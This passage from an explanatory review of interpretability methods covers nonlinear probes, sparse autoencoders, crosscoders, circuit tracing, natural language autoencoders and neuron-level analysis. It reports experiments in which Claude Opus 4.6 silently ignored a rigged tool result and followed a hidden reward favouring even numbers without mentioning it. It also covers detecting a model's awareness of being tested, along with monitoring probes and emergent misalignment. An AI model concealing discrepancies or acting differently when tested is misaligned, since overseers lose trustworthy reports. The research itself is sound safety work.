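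A second experiment used a small network, 16 units wide, that compares two pairs of vectors and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. Linear maps found the variables for the separate comparisons much harder to recover in the third layer than in earlier ones, but this difference disappeared with nonlinear maps. On a version of the network with random weights, the most complex map still reached over 80%. But nonlinear maps stayed near 50% for another algorithm, which first copies one of the vectors. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small for this algorithm, so "almost any algorithm" describes what unrestricted maps can do in theory more than what training achieves in practice.

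The most useful check was to train and test the maps on different names. Their accuracy then fell to a low level, which indicates that they had learned to handle particular names rather than the order of names in general. The ordinary split into training and test data in the main experiments did not reveal this problem because the new test sentences reused names from training.

### Detection and explanation

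These concerns matter little when a nonlinear probe is used as a detector. A company that wants to block cyberattacks needs a probe that catches them and rarely flags harmless prompts, whether Gemini represents "cyberattack" as such or the probe infers it from other features. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the 8% of prompts about which the probe was least certain. The combination had a lower error than either method alone, although the uncertainty in that comparison was large. Flash's judgments don't show how the monitored model represents attacks, and the accuracy of a sufficiently flexible probe may not either.

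A detector does need to work on the data it will meet in use, as the attention probe's failure on long prompts shows.

To explain a model, researchers have to limit the probe or map and make that limit part of their claim. Some function can read almost any property of the input from the activations, so it is more informative to show that a linear function can. Researchers could also choose a different limit. For example, they could claim that a property becomes decodable with a quadratic probe, and test whether the same probe fails on an untrained network and succeeds on names or digit pairs that it has not seen. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose the limit in general. They suggest linear maps where there is reason to expect linear features, and otherwise some trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

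Researchers can calculate exactly how much each pair of dimensions contributes to a polynomial probe's decision, but this does not necessarily explain the decision. The quadratic version gave a request for instructions to build a nuclear bomb a score of 18.11, but the strongest pairs that Oldfield and colleagues highlight contributed only 0.005 each. They acknowledge that so many small contributions mean little to a human reader.

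If probes have the same limits at every model size, the gap between a linear and a nonlinear probe could show whether a property becomes more linear as models grow. Oldfield and colleagues provide a small example with Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. On prompts held out from the training set, the polynomial probe closed 48%, 40% and 34% of the gap between the linear probe's F1 score and a perfect one, for layers between a quarter and a third of the way through each network. This would fit a gradual shift towards linear encoding, but on the separate test set the polynomial probe's gains were 0.8, −0.1 and 0.6 points, with no clear trend.

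## What other methods replace linear probes and linear approximations?

A probe, linear or nonlinear, can only test for a property that a researcher has already named. Other methods use unlabelled activations to find the features or computations that best account for them. These methods suit emergent behaviour because researchers may not know beforehand what will change inside the model. They all have nonlinear parts, but each also makes a linear assumption.

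### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. For an activation h, it computes

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

Here f lists the strengths of all the features, and ĥ is the reconstructed activation. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, with a length of one. Training chooses the matrices and constants to minimise the average of

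L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ

over many activations. The squared error keeps the reconstruction close to the original. The other term charges for every active feature, so most strengths end up at zero, and λ sets the price. Some versions drop this term and simply keep the k largest strengths.

The decoder, which turns f into ĥ, is linear, so the method assumes that activations are sums of directions. The encoder is only mildly nonlinear. It computes each strength as a linear function of the activation and sets negative values to zero, and Garg and colleagues proved that such a step doesn't let a probe read more features. A sparse autoencoder therefore changes how researchers find directions more than what counts as a feature.

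The penalty can also distort when a feature seems to appear. Suppose an activation contains a single feature with a true strength of s. The loss is lowest when the reported strength is s − λ/2, or zero if s is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a feature that grows steadily from 0 to 1 during training has a reported strength of zero until its true strength passes 0.2. A researcher who counts active features would date the feature's appearance too late, and might mistake steady growth for a sudden start.

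### Simple probes and random networks as baselines

If a sparse autoencoder recovers the features that a model uses, a classifier built from a few of them should do well, especially when training data is poor. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) by comparing probes on autoencoder features with simple probes on the original activations. Their tests included four situations where good features ought to help: few examples, unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differs from the training data. The autoencoder features had no consistent advantage.

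The features could still be meaningful. A probe on the activations can use everything in them, including whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct, so the dictionary could outperform it only by providing better directions than those learned from the labels. But if a researcher already has labels for a property, the result gives little reason to train a sparse autoencoder first. Dictionaries are more useful when nobody knows what to look for. In OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment, researchers found the toxic persona direction by comparing the activations of a whole dictionary of features before and after fine-tuning.

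A more serious problem is that sparse autoencoders also find plausible features in networks that have learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the activations had dimensions, and 32 features could be active at once. For 100 features per autoencoder, a language model wrote a description based on texts that activated the feature. The researchers tested each description by asking a language model to pick out the examples in which the marked tokens were the ones that activated the feature.

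In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. Scores fell nearly to chance in a control where every token got a new random vector each time it appeared, so the test was not too easy. Unlike the control, the random networks always start a token such as "cat" from the same vector, and their layers preserve enough of it for a dictionary to find a "cat" feature.

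The interpretability scores also rose with model size, whether or not the weights were random. Heap and colleagues suspect that the larger dictionaries contained more specific features, which are easier to describe. Scores could therefore rise with model size even if training had contributed nothing, so researchers who use sparse autoencoders to study emergence need to compare each model with a random network of the same size.

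The features did differ in kind, although the usual quality scores did not reflect this. In random networks, most features responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. In trained networks, they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as we would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts.

### One dictionary for several checkpoints

To find out when a feature forms, researchers have to recognise it in different checkpoints. Dictionaries that they train separately are hard to match, because each may divide the same activations differently. A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. If h_c is the activation of checkpoint c on a given token, then

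f = ReLU(Σ_c E_c h_c + b)

ĥ_c = D_c f + b_c

Each feature has one strength per token but a separate direction for every checkpoint. If the direction's length is close to zero in an early checkpoint and substantial in a later one, the feature probably formed between the two.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies this method to pairs and triplets of Pythia checkpoints. Replacing activations with their reconstructions usually raised the prediction loss by less than 0.2, even early in training. The study also estimates how much each feature affects performance on a task at each checkpoint. The table shows how this effect is divided among three checkpoints for three features.

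| What activates the feature | After 1 billion tokens | After 4 billion | After 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The token "-ists", as in "elitists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The token "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |

The first two features lose importance as training continues. The feature for "man" almost vanishes and then returns, which comparing only the first and last checkpoints would not show. Features also shift from detecting single tokens to detecting broader groups, such as nouns derived from verbs. This shift continues after accuracy has levelled off.

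A crosscoder can also show a break where a feature changed gradually. Each feature has the same strength at every checkpoint, so it has to respond to the same tokens throughout. Suppose a feature responds only to "-ists" at first and gradually comes to respond to all words for people with a certain belief. The crosscoder cannot represent this as one feature that widens, and may instead show a narrow feature that fades and a broad one that appears. The dates it gives are therefore most reliable for features whose meaning stays the same.

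### Transcoders and circuit tracing

A dictionary describes activations at one place in the network but not the computation that produced them. A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, except that it takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output:

MLP(x) ≈ W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

A transcoder can approximate an MLP block much better than a single linear map can, because different features activate for different inputs. A cross-layer transcoder extends this by letting each feature read from one layer and add to the output of that layer and all later ones.

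Circuit tracing uses transcoders to explain how a model arrived at a particular output:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record all the attention weights and normalisation factors.
2. Replace every MLP block with transcoder features, and hold the recorded weights and factors fixed.
3. Add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce the original output, so that the whole calculation is again exact for this prompt.
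4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one.
5. Discard the small contributions, draw the rest as a graph, and test it by changing features in the original model.

Step 4 is simple because everything between two features is now linear. If feature i has strength fᵢ and writes along the direction dᵢ, and feature j reads along the direction eⱼ, the contribution of i to j is

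fᵢ (eⱼ · J dᵢ)

where J is the Jacobian between the two places, with attention and normalisation held fixed. As with the detached Jacobian, this leaves out how the model computed its attention weights.

The error terms have no interpretation, and their effects accumulate. If 90% of every feature's input comes from other features and 10% from error terms, tracing the influences back through five steps accounts for only 59% of them. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, questions whether more features would close this gap, because it disputes the assumption that a large enough set of features would completely describe a model's computation.

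A graph can still help answer a specific question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code execution tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. In the graph, features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the question, and they contributed more to the final answer than the feature for 92 from the tool's output did. The model had apparently worked out the answer before it called the tool.

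However, each graph describes only one prompt. To study an emergent capability, researchers would need transcoders for models on both sides of the jump, and would have to check that the error terms were about equally large in both. Otherwise, a mechanism could seem to appear just because the second transcoder was better.

### Subspaces instead of directions

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders both assign one direction to each feature, which fits poorly with the circles and helices that models use to represent days and numbers. An article in Anthropic's interpretability series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, points out that the usual definition of a linear representation makes two separate claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they combine by addition. Researchers can give up the first claim and still assume the second.

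One way to do this is to give each feature a small group of directions. The reconstruction and the loss become

ĥ = Σ_g D_g z_g + b

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_g ‖z_g‖

where z_g is a point in the subspace of feature g, and the penalty depends only on how far this point is from zero. For days of the week on a circle of radius 1, every day costs the same. An ordinary sparse autoencoder could describe the circle with four directions (right, left, up and down), but a day halfway between two of them would then cost 1.41 instead of 1. The penalty is lower with a separate direction for each day, so training tends to break the circle into seven pieces. The result is an accurate list of days, but it no longer records that Tuesday lies next to Monday.

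Lee Sharkey of the interpretability company Goodfire makes the same criticism in *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast. His team therefore decomposes the network's weights instead of its activations, hoping to find the operations themselves, such as the rotation that turns each day into the next.

Goodfire also has a method that looks for multidimensional subspaces without labels. In *Thinking in Silico*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, the company's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, says the method found a subspace for rabbits in a vision model, with the ears in one part and the face in another. In a video of a walking wolf, the activations within one subspace changed in time with the animal's movement. These examples come from vision models and do not show how such subspaces change with model size. Researchers needed labelled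 dates to fit a curve to release dates in Llama 2, so their approach could not have revealed an unexpected feature. A method without labels could in principle show a curve forming during training before anyone knew what it represented.

Balsam expects researchers to need more than one tool. He predicts that they will use subspace methods for the residual stream and weight decomposition for attention, while the MLP blocks are already fairly easy to study.

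### Translating activations into text

The most radical alternative replaces the dictionary with ordinary language. An "activation oracle", as Karvonen and colleagues call it, is a language model that receives another model's activation and answers questions about it. Researchers train it on questions whose answers they know, for example because the answer is in the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model). Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles answer better if they first learn to reconstruct the surrounding text. Researchers don't know the answers to the most interesting questions, such as whether a model has recognised a test, so an oracle has to generalise to them from easier questions.

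Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid the need for answers. Their natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study and works in three steps:

1. The researchers take an activation h from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.
2. The first copy, called the verbalizer, receives h in place of a word and writes a short description z.
3. The second copy, called the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a vector ĥ.

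Both copies learn to minimize ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor can do this by ordinary regression. The verbalizer outputs a sequence of separate words, so it learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they led to a good reconstruction. Both copies first train on summaries of the text before each activation, because otherwise the verbalizer writes nonsense.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

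FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. The initial summaries give an FVE of about 0.3–0.4, and training raises it to 0.6–0.8. Between 20% and 40% of the variance is therefore still missing from the descriptions, and the J-space ablations showed that an even smaller share can be decisive.

A description can express a relation between concepts, which a list of features cannot. The method is still partly linear, because the reconstructor ends with a linear map plus a constant, and the researchers test descriptions by adding vectors to activations.

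### Checking the descriptions

One such test used the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which Opus 4.6 completed with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese. They then had the reconstructor turn both versions into vectors and added the difference to the model's activation. The rhyme changed about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house".

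Steering with a vector made from text about mice might simply make the word "mouse" more likely, but another experiment is harder to explain this way. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included a reward formula in the system prompt that favoured even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then edited the descriptions, changing only "reward" to "penalty" so that they said even numbers were penalised, and added the resulting vector at a single token. Odd numbers became much more common.

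The method has also helped explain unexpected behaviour that appeared during training. Early checkpoints of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language long before the model wrote in it, and often before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples in the data. An ordinary probe for "Russian" could have detected the same signal, but only if someone had thought to look for Russian.

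### Invented details

The descriptions often contain false statements, a problem Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call confabulation. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Statements about the general theme were more often correct than names or supposed quotations, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

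The training objective helps explain the errors. A false name from the right period of Korean history may still help the reconstructor produce a vector for Korean history. When the researchers deleted single statements from the descriptions, deleting true ones hurt the reconstruction most, and deleting false statements related to the text hurt it more than deleting unrelated ones. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training, so a higher FVE does not make individual details more trustworthy.

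The two copies could also have developed a private code, in which the wording carries information a human reader would miss. There was little sign of this, since paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly.

All of these checks compare descriptions with a text that the researchers can read, which isn't possible for a claim that the model has recognised a test. To check such claims, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect whether the model recognises a test. They compared evaluations with real use, steered the model's awareness of evaluation, and rewrote test scenarios to make them more realistic. The descriptions mentioned testing more or less often as expected, even when the model's written answers hardly ever mentioned it.

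They counted a transcript as aware if any of 50 descriptions from it referred to an evaluation. This rule could easily produce false alarms. If each description had a 1% chance of mistakenly mentioning a test, about 39% of ordinary transcripts would count as aware. Only 2 of 50 transcripts of real programming work counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. This is good evidence that the descriptions track something related to testing, but weaker evidence about what the model represents, because the verbalizer is also a capable language model. It could infer that a scenario is a test from an activation that encodes only that the scenario looks artificial, much as a nonlinear probe can compute a property that the model never computed.

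This also makes it hard to compare model sizes. Each verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it describes, so a larger model gets a more capable verbalizer. The natural language autoencoder for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than the ones for the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5, yet it did best on four of five tests of whether the descriptions recovered known information. Opus may represent that information more clearly, or its verbalizer may just be better at guessing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against treating the three models as a controlled comparison.

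### Does each neuron have one job?

Researchers train dictionaries and verbalizers as second models because the original seemed unreadable. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that training a second model is mostly unnecessary. His essay is about neurons, the individual numbers between the two matrices of an MLP block. Each neuron has a fixed direction in the residual stream, and the block adds that direction multiplied by the neuron's value. The value depends nonlinearly on the input. In many recent models it can be positive or negative, so Cammarata treats the two signs as separate "poles".

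In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and roughly 2–4% are not yet understood. He attributes most of the apparent mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and branches out to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things.

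Cammarata led a project at OpenAI in 2023 that could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the 1.7% and 90% figures do not measure the same thing, and a recount supports him. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL. Since the model has not changed, the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools and a different definition. Only the remaining difference, between 70% and 90%, could reflect a change in the models.

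The main dispute is over what counts as a single meaning. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda found the work interesting but thought the essay too generous on this point, and that several of its examples still looked mixed to him. Cammarata concedes that the percentage depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what one regards as a single thing. For example, "Do it yourself" and "iy" count as one job only if the neuron's history matters as well as its present behaviour.

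According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that explanations of neurons may be incomplete, because a neuron whose usual role is known could have another role in combination with other neurons. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could help represent a harmful plan whenever a neuron for socks is also active.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, in which single neurons respond to unrelated concepts. Superposition can occur even if every neuron in a layer responds to only one concept, because the layer may add the neurons' directions to a residual stream with too few dimensions to keep them separate.

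### Strong activations and unrelated outputs

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, tested neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron values in the chosen experts to zero on every token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

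The team also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using only the description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because recognising the topic may be enough. A harder test switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. The predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

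These results apply mainly to strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues say some neurons do have several unrelated roles. An average loss can also hide serious damage to particular abilities, as Sonnet 4.5's fluent writing did after J-space ablation.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. They read each neuron's output direction with the Jacobian lens, so their analysis still relies on a linear approximation. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the name "John" more likely. In about 1% or less of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

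This helps explain why earlier researchers found neurons so confusing, since a neuron with varied inputs can still have a consistent effect. But the 1% figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. The 1% figure measures what a neuron contributes on one occasion, so a neuron could still contribute different things on different occasions.

### Narrower neurons, but more of them

Cammarata also claims that neurons in larger models respond to a narrower range of things, which makes them easier to recognise. His clearest evidence comes from versions of an improved image model that he trained across a 300-fold range of sizes. In small versions, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while in larger ones separate neurons responded to specific kinds. Evidence from language models also supports the claim. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024) found that larger models have more neurons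 that detect particular tokens, and also more that never activate.

If this is right, it may explain why some dedicated neurons appear only in models above a certain size. For example, a small model may have no neuron for one make of car because a broader neuron responds to that make as well as others.

However, narrower neurons do not necessarily make a model's predictions easier to explain. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test of Tigges and colleagues on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons in each model had to stay active on each token to keep the rise in loss at 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many active. The other families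 without mixture-of-experts layers showed the same pattern.

| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

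These numbers are also relevant to superposition. The residual stream of the largest Gemma 3 model has 5,376 dimensions. If 286,000 neurons write to it on a single token, there are about 53 neurons per dimension, so most of their directions must overlap with many others. The neurons write in different layers, and many probably contribute to the same concepts, but some very likely interfere with each other.

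The team also questions how typical the companion paper's model is. Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that processes every token. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons rather than 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because each expert receives only certain tokens. When the team sorted the same tokens into groups with a standard clustering method, the neurons looked almost as selective within those groups. The team has not yet run this check on Tigges and colleagues' model.

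None of this tests the 90% estimate directly, because a model can need many neurons that each have one job. In late November 2026, inneratom-ai announced a labelling study to check the estimate. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons with trained tools in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons they selected without labelled examples detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than trained classifiers. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did.

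In the same work, Shone and Dunlap compare fine-tuned models, including some with emergent misalignment, with their original versions neuron by neuron. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had, which agrees with OpenAI's account of a persona learned before fine-tuning. Because both versions have the same neurons, researchers can compare them without training a dictionary of features or checking whether those features still match. This advantage disappears between models of different sizes, because a neuron in one model has no fixed counterpart in the other.
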